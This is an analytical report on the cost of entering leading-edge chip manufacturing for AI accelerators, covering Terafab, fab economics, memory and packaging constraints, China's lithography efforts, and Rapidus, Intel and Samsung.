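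赵 reports in *未来5年砸出今年全年市场规模？* that UBS suggests $55 billion might buy two logic fabs, each with 20,000 wafer starts a month, plus capacity for 80,000 memory wafers. At the press estimate of $25–35 billion each, the logic fabs alone would cost $50–70 billion. Either UBS expects fabs to be far cheaper than that, or the $55 billion will buy less than UBS suggests.

In November, reports appeared that Terafab had told toolmakers of a much larger target. It wants to start a million wafers a month, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. Some reports give the date as by 2032, while Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* puts it later. The logic wafers alone would require 15 modules of 20,000 wafers a month each, costing $375–525 billion in total. Even the $119 billion budget would pay for only three or four modules.

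That would still leave Terafab far from Musk's goal of making enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power. The investment firm Bernstein calculated that this would take about 25 million logic wafers a year and 142 to 358 fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. Terafab's 300,000 logic wafers a month come to 3.6 million a year, about a seventh of that. Tom's Hardware disputes some of Bernstein's assumptions about fabs but agrees that the goal would cost trillions of dollars.

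### Terafab in late 2026

Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that work on the first phase of Musk's Terafab began in October. UBS expects a pilot line in 2027 at the earliest. Musk had planned to start with a smaller fab in Austin. Fortune (2026) points out that he has no background in chip production and often promises more than he delivers. SpaceX warned investors in May that Terafab might fail, and Electrek (2026) found that its partners had not agreed to any binding terms.

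The project's most promising way to save money may be to avoid developing its own process. It plans to use Intel's 14A process for logic, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk, Samsung kadar bellek üretmek için kolları sıvadı*. UBS expects Intel to license the manufacturing steps and know-how, as IBM once did for AMD. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that developing a process costs about as much as the fab, so a cheap licence could cut a newcomer's initial outlay by up to half. Because the licensor could refuse, it and its government would have a say in who enters the industry.

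TSMC may also take part, but control of the fab is in dispute. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that his company would have to run it, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026). Musk replied that his companies would build and operate the fab, though he did not rule out leasing parts of it to TSMC. DonanımHaber reports that the terms are under negotiation again. The project is still seeking help from Intel and TSMC despite its large budget, which suggests that it cannot easily get manufacturing experience any other way.

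TSMC's plans nearby don't suggest that fabs are about to become cheaper. The company has applied for tax relief on a possible $22.6 billion campus in the next county, with $8.6 billion for buildings and other property and $14 billion for equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Production would not begin until 2031.

### What AI has done for manufacturing so far

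AI is better established in chip design than in chipmaking. Google has used a machine-learning system since 2020 to arrange components on its AI chips, although outside researchers dispute how much it improves on older software. Such tools can shorten a design project, but they don't lower the cost of the fab needed to make the chips.

Most of the recent figures for manufacturing come from companies with something to sell. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC claims that using AI to help compare and adjust machine settings cut the time to validate new tools and reach volume production by more than 20%. TSMC also uses AI to choose settings, schedule wafers and decide when to clean a machine's chambers. It has not published the data behind the 20%, and it gives no figure for how much the other uses raise output.

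Even if AI does cut validation time by 20%, costs would fall only slightly. A $30 billion fab written off over five years costs $500 million a month. If validation normally took six months, the cut would save about five weeks, worth about $600 million, or 2% of the fab's price. If AI also got 10% more wafers out of every machine, a fab would need 9% fewer machines, which would lower its price by another 6–7%.

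In a 2023 *Nature* study by Keren Kanarik and colleagues, mostly at the toolmaker Lam Research, engineers and algorithms competed to develop an etching step in a simulation. The engineers did better at the start, when they had little data, and the algorithms did better at the final adjustments. Having engineers start and algorithms finish halved the cost of reaching the target. This result may not carry over to a whole leading-edge process, which has thousands of steps that affect one another, because the study covered only one simulated step.

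A larger gain could come from AI that replaces some of the experience a newcomer lacks. But engineers using it would still have to wait for each batch of wafers to be finished. If a full production run takes three months, they can learn from only four successive runs a year, however well they choose each experiment. Better simulations would ease that limit, but they depend on data that only established chipmakers have. So for now, AI probably helps TSMC more than its would-be rivals.

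Robots could save more in building fabs than in running them, at least in the United States, because automated vehicles already carry the wafers inside modern fabs. In TSMC's Texas plan, buildings and other property make up 38% of the budget, so halving their cost would reduce the total by 19%. The plan runs into the 2030s and doesn't appear to include any such saving.

### Copying a fab that works

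Standardisation has a better record, at least within one company. TSMC uses the same recipes, machine settings and measurements across its large sites, so that several fabs can operate as one. It also brings its research and factory teams together early, and claims that because of this it transferred its 2 nm process to the fabs 20% faster than its 3 nm process.

These methods lower the cost of a company's later fabs but not its first, because a newcomer has no working fab to copy unless another company licenses one to it, as Intel might for Terafab.

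### If chips stop shrinking

Costs could also fall if progress slows. Once owners have written off the cost of a fab, it can keep making chips for very little. *Economics after Moore's Law*, written when four firms remained at the leading edge, therefore predicted that the price of older chips would fall steeply.

If no better process arrives, the cost of a given chipmaking capability would fall for newcomers as well as existing chipmakers, even if nobody invented a cheaper machine. A machine that once became obsolete in five years might stay profitable for ten, which would halve its yearly cost. Patents generally expire 20 years after filing, so a newcomer could copy more of the process each year. Owners would sell used machines, and rival toolmakers, including Chinese ones, would have time to match the existing equipment.

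Recent prices do not fit this prediction, because capacity that foundries wrote off long ago has become more expensive to buy. The ten largest foundries are expected to use nearly 90% of their eight-inch wafer capacity in 2026, and several have raised prices, according to TrendForce figures in LaPedus. TSMC is also cutting back its older twelve-inch capacity, which may let smaller foundries charge more.

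This is a weak test, though, because leading-edge technology is still advancing. TSMC has reason to give up older production as long as newer chips earn more. Prices also depend on demand, so they can rise in a shortage even as production costs fall. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the expansion in older twelve-inch processes, and that new capacity could bring prices down quickly if demand weakens.

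Second-hand machines may also stay scarce at the nodes that matter for AI. TSMC reuses most of its 5 nm tools for 3 nm production, so it has little reason to sell them. If process technology stopped advancing, few machines would come up for sale either, because their owners would keep using them. Newcomers would have to wait until demand fell or a manufacturer left the business.

### The money may move to packaging

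When chipmakers can no longer shrink a product's transistors, they can still improve it by stacking dies or fitting more of them into one package. TSMC expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, and its capacity for stacking dies directly by 90%. Over five years, those rates would multiply capacity 19-fold and 25-fold. Its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity is growing by 25% a year, which would only triple it over five years.

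If transistors stopped improving, newcomers could therefore have to catch up in another technology, such as die stacking. A firm that mastered 2 nm would still sell a worse accelerator if it could not stack dies as its rivals did.

Packaging, however, has been easier to enter than leading-edge logic. Because TSMC could not meet demand, its customers have turned to Intel and to packaging specialists such as SPIL and Amkor. A joint venture in Singapore plans to start making the silicon wiring layer in 2027 under a TSMC licence. TSMC converted a former display factory into a packaging plant, which it expects to handle over 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. If spending shifts from transistors to packaging, the total cost of staying competitive may keep rising while more firms become able to do part of the work.

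### What happened with solar cells and display panels

Two related industries show what cheaper production can do to the number of producers.

| Industry | Price of the product | Price of a factory | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Down by more than 99% since the mid-1970s | Much lower per unit of output, though factories grew | Many firms, but over 80% of production in China |
| LCD panels | Down steeply per square metre | Up to several billion dollars for the largest | Fewer firms, with most capacity now in China |

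Solar panels became cheaper by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made doubled. After n doublings, the cost is

*starting cost × 0.8ⁿ*

so ten doublings reduce it by almost 90%. Newcomers could buy complete production lines from equipment makers, and a solar cell needs perhaps a dozen main steps, compared with thousands for an advanced chip. A small defect also usually makes a solar cell slightly less efficient, whereas it can make a processor useless.

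Solar output also grew very fast. With a 20% learning rate, costs fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows by 30% a year, a doubling takes about 2.6 years and costs fall by about 8% a year. At 6% growth, a doubling takes about 12 years and costs fall by less than 2% a year. If the chip frontier stopped advancing because demand had dried up, learning would therefore lower costs only slowly.

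Display panels became cheaper because manufacturers built bigger factories. They moved from glass sheets of about a tenth of a square metre in the early 1990s to nearly ten square metres, which let them cut many more screens from each sheet. A factory for the largest sheets costs more than $6 billion. Japanese firms lost their early lead to South Korean and Taiwanese firms, and Chinese firms then expanded with state support. Samsung stopped making LCD panels in 2022.

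Production in both industries became concentrated in China even though the products were cheap, partly because of subsidies and large domestic suppliers. That put it beyond the direct reach of Western governments. But Chinese panel makers still buy most of their exposure machines from Nikon and Canon, so Japan kept a bottleneck in display production after losing most of the factories.

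## How large and how advanced a fab would a new producer of AI chips need?

A newcomer that only wants chips for its own AI models could use a much less advanced process than TSMC's newest. A 7 nm-class fab with a tenth of the capacity of a commercial module could make the processors for a cluster of half a million accelerators in roughly a year. Its wafers would cost several times what TSMC charges, so it would fail as a business. Getting enough memory would probably be harder than making the processors.

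### Where the penalty for older chips comes from

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made the best-known case against older chips in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They concluded that using older AI chips would raise overall costs at least tenfold. A companion brief, CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, gives the same factor over a chip's three-year life, but classes chips of 16 nm or smaller as state of the art. The tenfold increase therefore applies to chips made on processes older than 16 nm, not to 7 nm chips.

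Among recent nodes, manufacturing accounts for little of the penalty for using an older one. The article *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces CSET's estimates of foundry prices in 2020.

| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Investment per wafer of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | $11,220 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | $13,169 |
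| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | $14,267 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | $16,746 |

Dividing the price per wafer by the price per chip gives 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5 nm, so the table evidently compares chips with equal numbers of transistors. On that basis, a 16/12 nm chip cost only 39% more than a 5 nm chip, and a 7 nm chip cost slightly less than a 5 nm chip.

Electricity matters more, because larger transistors use more energy each time they switch. If the $238 chip draws 300 watts around the clock and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity costs about $630, more than twice the price of the chip. An older chip that needs five times as much energy for the same work would use over $3,000 of electricity, so the price of the chip would be a small part of the total cost.

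Most buyers pay far more than $238. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000, according to Epoch AI, and three years of electricity for a 1,000-watt accelerator costs about $2,100, or 5% of that. Electricity can cost more than the hardware only for someone who gets accelerators at close to production cost. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200, an earlier Nvidia accelerator, cost $3,480. A producer with similar component costs but four times the energy use would spend $8,400 on electricity over three years, more than twice what it spent on components. Accelerators may not last three years, and a shorter life makes the hardware a larger share of the total. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives estimates of one to three years.

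### A 7 nm accelerator in 2026

The Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 950 is a current example of what an older process can do. SMIC makes it on a 7 nm-class process without EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI compares the 950DT version with the B300, which TSMC makes on a process from its 5 nm family.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
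|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75× |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 2× |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| Peak speed per dollar (trillion operations a second) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4× |
| Bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

About half of the gap in speed comes from die size. Huawei's chip has two dies of roughly 400 mm² each, probably because smaller dies have better yield, while Nvidia's has two that are each close to the maximum of about 850 mm². For an equal area of silicon, Nvidia's chip is still just over three times as fast. Epoch AI attributes this remaining gap to transistor density and differences in design, clock speed and power.

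Epoch AI assumed a price for Huawei's chip, and the comparison is sensitive to that assumption. Brandsit's *Huawei 950PR* reports a starting price of about $6,900 for a version with the same processor and slower memory. At that price a buyer would get 0.29 trillion operations a second per dollar, not far below Nvidia's 0.34. Tom's Hardware reports that demand has since pushed the price up by about 20%. A selling price is also weak evidence of what the chip costs to make.

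The energy penalty is easier to estimate. TrendForce relays a figure of 600 watts for a card built on the 950PR. If that card reaches the chip's full speed and a B300 draws 1,000–1,400 watts, the B300 does three to four times as much computation per watt. The ratio between newer and older Nvidia chips is similar. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020.

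A penalty of three to four times is much smaller than one of ten times, but it grows if the newcomer doesn't improve its technology. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that performance per watt in the leading AI supercomputers rose 34% a year. At that rate, a producer that made no progress for four years would fall a further 3.2 times behind. Epoch AI expects the gap in speed per chip between Nvidia and Huawei to widen from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, partly because Nvidia is putting more silicon in each package.

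### How much could better design make up?

The comparison with Huawei mixes two disadvantages, an older process and a less experienced designer. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tries to isolate the first. It divides a program's running time into a share b limited by memory bandwidth, a share c limited by arithmetic and a share l limited by delays. A newer process speeds up each part by a different factor s, so

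*overall speedup = 1 ÷ (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l)*

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm could make arithmetic 14.5 times faster and delays 2.6 times shorter, but it wouldn't increase memory bandwidth, since a designer can attach the same memory to either chip. The article treats large language models as typically spending 64% of their running time on arithmetic, 26% limited by memory bandwidth and 10% on delays. With those shares, its model gives an overall speedup of 2.9 times. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a speedup of only 1.45 times.

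The model's predictions are close to measured results for two Nvidia chips. It predicted that the A100 would run a language model 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, and the measured figure was 2.1.

*Defying Moore* also argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could beat both the A100 and the H100, a 5 nm-class chip from 2022. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report on China's AI chips makes the milder claim that specialised chips from older nodes can still outperform more general ones. But the 12 nm result comes from simulation rather than a manufactured chip, and companies with access to 3 nm can specialise their designs too. The assumption of equal memory bandwidth also fails for a newcomer that cannot get high-bandwidth memory. So 1.45 is best read as the penalty for a 7 nm producer whose designers and memory suppliers are as good as Nvidia's.

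### Who would accept the penalty?

A cloud company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to accept less capable ones. A company under export controls might accept them, and so might a government that wants a supply that no other country can cut off. Huawei already has many such customers, judging by the $12 billion of AI chip revenue it expects this year. But according to Epoch AI, Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

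These buyers can afford the extra electricity. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 B300s would take 675,000 Ascend 950s, which would draw about 400 megawatts instead of 100–140. The extra power would cost around $200 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $4 billion for the B300s themselves. Finding a site with another 300 megawatts may be harder than paying for the power.

The cost penalty that buyers will tolerate may differ between training and running models, depending on the work. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese developers using Nvidia's older chips could match the top American supercomputers at about 50% more cost for training, and at one to five times the cost for running models.

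### What 2,000 wafers a month could produce

A fab that starts 2,000 wafers a month processes 24,000 a year. As in the earlier example, each wafer is assumed to have room for 60 large dies of about 800 mm². The two dies in an Ascend 950 have the same total area, so each good die represents the silicon in one accelerator of that class. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%. CSET's prices are based on 71 chips per wafer, at about 600 mm² each. These have roughly the same total area as 53 of the larger dies, out of a possible 60, which roughly matches the top of Epoch AI's range. The table adds an assumed yield of 25% for a struggling newcomer.

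| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per year | Time to make 520,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 51 | 1,224,000 | 5 months |
| 50% | 30 | 720,000 | 9 months |
| 25% | 15 | 360,000 | 17 months |

The last column uses the size of Huawei's planned 950DT cluster, which would link over 520,000 of the chips, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 AI chips, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* notes. Even at 25% yield, the small fab would make 25,000 chips in under a month.

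Keeping up with the largest clusters would take a bigger fab. xAI's Colossus, the world's leading cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 Nvidia chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading system doubles every nine months, so the trend implies a cluster equal to about 800,000 H100s by September 2026. An Ascend 950DT has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so matching that cluster would take about 1.6 million of them. At 50% yield, a fab would need about 4,400 wafer starts a month to make that many in a year, which is still under a quarter of the capacity of a single 20,000-wafer module.

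### Why no foundry would build such a fab

Thompson and Spanuth's estimate implies that developing a process cost $7 billion in 2017, when 7 nm was the next node. A fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month makes 120,000 wafers in five years, so recovering that sum would add $58,000 to the cost of each wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC sells a finished 3 nm wafer for about $20,000 and a 5 nm wafer for $17,500. To bring the development cost per wafer down to a tenth of the 5 nm price, a producer would need about 67,000 wafer starts a month over the same five years.

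The fab itself would cost $2.5–3.5 billion, based on the press estimate for 2 nm-class capacity. CSET's figure for 7 nm implies only about $340 million, but that figure is an average from when prices were lower, and it doesn't account for machines that would sit idle in a small fab. Equipment for a 7 nm-class fab is cheaper than for a 2 nm one, so $3 billion is a guess that errs on the high side.

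Process development raises the outlay to $10 billion, or about $83,000 per wafer over five years. CSET allows $7,000 for other costs and markup on a 7 nm wafer, which brings the total to $90,000. That is nearly ten times what TSMC charged in 2020, so no chip designer with access to TSMC would pay it.

The cost is easier to justify per accelerator than per wafer. At $90,000 per wafer, each good die costs about $1,800 at 85% yield, $3,000 at 50% and $6,000 at 25%. Even $6,000 is only 30% of the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT, so a buyer that wants accelerators for its own use could justify a fab that would bankrupt a foundry.

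The $7 billion for development is the least certain part of the estimate. It is based on what an experienced chipmaker spends. A newcomer might spend much more, or much less if it licensed or stole a working process.

### Memory would need a bigger fab than logic

In 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity, according to Epoch AI. Logic capacity has since become scarce too. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines have run at or above their planned capacity since late 2025 and that customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028.

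At 50% yield, the small fab would make enough chips for 720,000 accelerators a year. If each carried 144 gigabytes of memory, like the 950DT, they would need about 104 million gigabytes in total. That would cost $1.6 billion a year at $15 per gigabyte, a price that Epoch AI calls very conservative. A newcomer would still have to outbid Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to take about half of the world's supply in 2026.

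The memory is no easier to make. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to CNAS. Epoch AI cites an estimate that China's CXMT is raising its high-bandwidth memory capacity from 5,000 to 30,000 wafer starts a month during 2026. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, to supply Huawei with enough for only about 240,000 accelerators this year, at 96 gigabytes each. The small logic fab would need more than four times that much memory. CXMT's yields should improve, and Huawei does not receive all of its output, but a new producer would probably still need a memory fab several times the size of its logic fab, and a second manufacturing process to run in it.

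The cost of memory is rising. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose more than sixfold in 2025, and the head of SK hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers used to get more output from existing fabs by packing cells more densely, but density has barely improved for a decade, so increasing supply now requires building more fabs. Manufacturers are reluctant to do so because earlier booms ended in gluts that reduced the industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three.

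Huawei has found a partial way around the shortage. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR chip uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR suits processing a user's prompt, because the chip then does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. It is much less suited to generating the answer, which requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

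### Packaging and software

Packaging is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. If a packaging wafer holds about 28 accelerators the size of the Ascend, the small fab would need around 2,300 wafers a month, or 2% of TSMC's capacity. At Epoch AI's figure of $12,000 per wafer for the simpler kind of CoWoS, packaging would cost $450 per accelerator and about $325 million a year.

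The packaging shortage has eased, but it reportedly still led analysts to cut their 2026 forecast for Google's chips from four million to three million, according to CNAS. Packaging capacity is growing quickly, so packaging is more likely than memory to become cheaper.

A newcomer with its own packaging line would have to learn to run it, and mistakes would be expensive because each failed package destroys a good processor die and its memory. Established lines for the simpler kind of packaging succeed 95–99% of the time. A producer with a 70% success rate would need 36% more processor dies and memory than one with a 95% rate for the same output.

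Entry costs a newcomer about $10 billion upfront plus $1.9 billion a year if it can buy memory and packaging. Having to make its own memory could easily double the upfront cost, because it would need a larger fab and another process.

A new producer would also need software that lets thousands of chips work together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. It went back to Nvidia chips for that model. DeepSeek now runs its own services on Ascend chips, Tom's Hardware reports, so the software is good enough for some work. But a newcomer's first cluster would still do less than its chips' peak speeds suggest.

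### Could a different kind of chip use a cheaper fab?

One proposal is to build a finished model into the circuit, so that the wiring stores the model's parameters. The chip would no longer have to fetch them from high-bandwidth memory, which would relieve the newcomer's worst shortage, but it would need a great deal of silicon. A model with a trillion four-bit parameters contains four trillion bits. At one transistor per bit and 113 million transistors per square millimetre, the density of SMIC's best process in mass production, storage alone would fill 44 dies of 800 mm². At 12 nm it would fill about 110, since *Defying Moore* puts a circuit's area at 12 nm at 2.5 times its area at 7 nm.

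Such a chip could not train a new model, and each new model would require new masks and another production run. The approach therefore suits an owner that wants to run one model at huge scale for a long time.

Photonic chips do part of the arithmetic with light. An old fab can print their wide channels, but the system still needs electronic chips to store data and to convert it to light and back. Superconducting chips lose almost no energy as heat in their wires, and their circuits can be coarse. But they work only near absolute zero, so the savings on the fab have to cover the cost of refrigeration, and they need memory fast enough to match them. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* treats new computing approaches as possible for 2030 or later. For a newcomer starting before then, a conventional 7 nm-class chip is more realistic.

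## Is money what keeps new producers out?

A newcomer might need about $10 billion for a small 7 nm-class fab and a process to run in it, not including the cost of memory. Many governments and several technology companies could raise that sum, but very few have tried to make their own AI processors. China, Japan's Rapidus, Intel and Samsung have all spent heavily on chipmaking without catching up with TSMC, which shows that a producer needs more than money.

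### China has money but not the best machines

China's main state chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or nearly $100 billion in total. That would pay for three or four leading-edge fabs at the press estimate of $25–35 billion each. But Chinese companies cannot buy the EUV machines needed to equip one. ASML told Reuters it had never sold any to a customer in China, according to Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Since 2018, the United States has pressed the Netherlands to block such sales.

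SMIC therefore prints its most advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and multiple patterning. Its newest process, N+3, is in the 7 nm class, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei processor made on N+3. The chip had denser circuits than earlier SMIC chips but was still much less efficient than foreign rivals.

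SMIC does not publish its yields. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) repeats a rumour that only 30% of its 7 nm chips work.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output also come from unnamed sources, and the figures for 2026 are plans. 陳 reports the Wall Street Journal's figures for Taiwanese readers, and MEXC's *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* reports Bloomberg's.

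| What the estimate counts | 2025 | 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Huawei AI chips | About 750,000 | About 1.5 million | Wall Street Journal, in 陳 |
| Ascend 950 chips | Not given | About 750,000 | Wall Street Journal, in 陳 |
| Ascend 910C chips | About 300,000 | About 600,000 | Bloomberg, in MEXC |
| All Ascend dies | Not given | Up to 1.6 million | Bloomberg, in MEXC |

Bloomberg's total for 2026 may amount to only about half as many accelerators as the Journal's. Bloomberg counts dies, and the 910C and the 950 each contain two, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of these accelerators. Bloomberg's estimate is older, and Huawei may have raised its plans since. The Journal's sources may also be counting smaller chips.

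Even the higher total would not need much of China's advanced capacity. If each wafer has room for 60 accelerators' worth of silicon and the yield is 30%, 1.5 million accelerators would take about 7,000 wafer starts a month. Nikkei Asia, as relayed by MForum.ru, reports that China has capacity for 20,000 a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, and the Journal gives about 30,000 for advanced chips in 2025. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips use some of the rest.

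Huawei nonetheless admits that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028. If he is right, yields on such large chips are probably worse than 30%, or other products are taking most of the wafers. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could also explain the shortfall in finished accelerators.

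Chinese chipmakers reportedly plan to reach 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. The additional fabs would cost about $80 billion, based on CSET's 2020 figure for investment in 7 nm capacity. China has already put nearly $100 billion into one fund, so it could plausibly raise that much, but its chipmakers would still need the chipmaking equipment.

### Can China make its own machines?

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities require chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The authorities relax the rule for advanced lines, where Chinese machines are not yet good enough. Estimates of the share Chinese toolmakers actually supply range from under a fifth to about a third, depending on the year and what the analyst counts.

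Lithography is China's weakest area. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. SMIC needs such machines for its 7 nm process, but starting production does not show that these ones are accurate or reliable enough for it. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says he has not yet heard of mass production with a DUV machine that China announced a few years ago.

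China is also trying to build EUV machines. Sources told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had made no working chips by the end of that year. The team used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Its biggest problem is that it cannot get mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

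In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of the parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives the source's power as 15 watts, a fortieth of the 600 watts from ASML's current sources. If speed falls in proportion to power, a machine with this source would expose five or six wafers an hour instead of 220. That is too slow for a commercial foundry, but a state that wanted only 2,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV exposures, could in principle manage with about ten such machines if the optics worked and the machines rarely stopped.

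Forecasts for a usable Chinese EUV machine differ by decades:

| Forecast | Date or delay |
|---|---|
| Government goal for working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to that project | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, for commercial sale of its light source | 2029–2031 |
| Ahn, for a machine capable of mass production | Unlikely within ten years |
| Analysts cited by 陳, for matching today's technology | At least ten years, perhaps fifty |

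Some of these dates are compatible, because a prototype could make a few working chips years before a factory could depend on it. ASML took 18 years to go from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. At the same pace, the Shenzhen team would reach commercial chips in 2043. It should be faster, since it has former ASML staff and knows that the method works. However, Nikon and Canon also had long experience in lithography, and neither brought an EUV machine to market, as Ahn points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*.

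Huawei is also trying to get around its lack of machines through design. It claims that a layout with shorter wires will give its chips the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process within five years. TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough* notes that the company provided no independent performance data.

### Rapidus can buy the machines but lacks experience

Rapidus is a better test of whether money is enough, because it can buy from ASML. The company, founded in 2022, wants to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido, Japan. It needs about ¥4 trillion ($25 billion) to reach 25,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*.

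Most of this money comes from the state. Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026) puts planned government support at more than ¥3 trillion by the end of fiscal 2027. According to Rapidus (2026), 32 companies, including Sony, SoftBank and Canon, have invested ¥167.6 billion, about 4% of what Rapidus needs. The government also holds a share that lets it veto major decisions.

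Rapidus licenses its transistor technology from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to IBM's American facilities for training, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). IBM can teach Rapidus how to make a 2 nm transistor, but it has no recent experience of mass production to pass on because it gave up its own chip factories in 2015.

The test results reflect that gap. Rapidus made working transistors in July 2025, three months after it opened its pilot line. Next it had to make working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, which usually needs six transistors per cell. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, citing Bloomberg, says the company missed its summer 2026 target for this and was struggling to control dust in its cleanroom.

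TSMC was much further along than Rapidus at the same distance from mass production. More than half of TSMC's 2 nm SRAM test chips worked in April 2023, more than 80% a year later and more than 90% in May 2025. Mass production started about half a year later, so TSMC took about two and a half years to get there from a 50% yield on a test chip. If Rapidus reached 50% in early 2027 and then improved as fast as TSMC did, it would start mass production in mid-2029.

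In December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. It still plans to make simpler ones by March 2028. The company told Reuters that customers were asking for more demanding specifications, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), relaying a Nikkei report, attributes the delay to technical difficulties and says it affects high-performance AI chips. Both explanations can be true, since a more experienced foundry might have met the new specifications on time.

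DonanımHaber's *Japonya'nın 2 nm çip hedefi tehlikede* reports that Bloomberg's sources think Rapidus could still succeed a few years late. Inexperience may therefore delay a newcomer without keeping it out for good, as long as its backers keep paying.

Rapidus also has to find customers. At $30,000 a wafer, 25,000 wafers a month would bring in $9 billion a year, about 8% of what TSMC earns from its most advanced processes. Rapidus said in February that it was talking to more than 60 companies. One executive at a potential customer told Reuters that his company could not move everything from TSMC, because TSMC might not take the company back if Rapidus failed (Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026)). Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees an opportunity for Rapidus with companies whose orders are too small to get capacity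 at TSMC.

### Intel and Samsung have nearly everything except customers

Samsung began making 3 nm chips with gate-all-around transistors in 2022, three years before TSMC adopted the design. It had money, EUV machines and decades of experience, but press reports described poor yields, and most customers chose TSMC, which still used an older type of transistor. Samsung remains a distant second to TSMC in contract chipmaking, although it has won some large orders, including a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in 2025.

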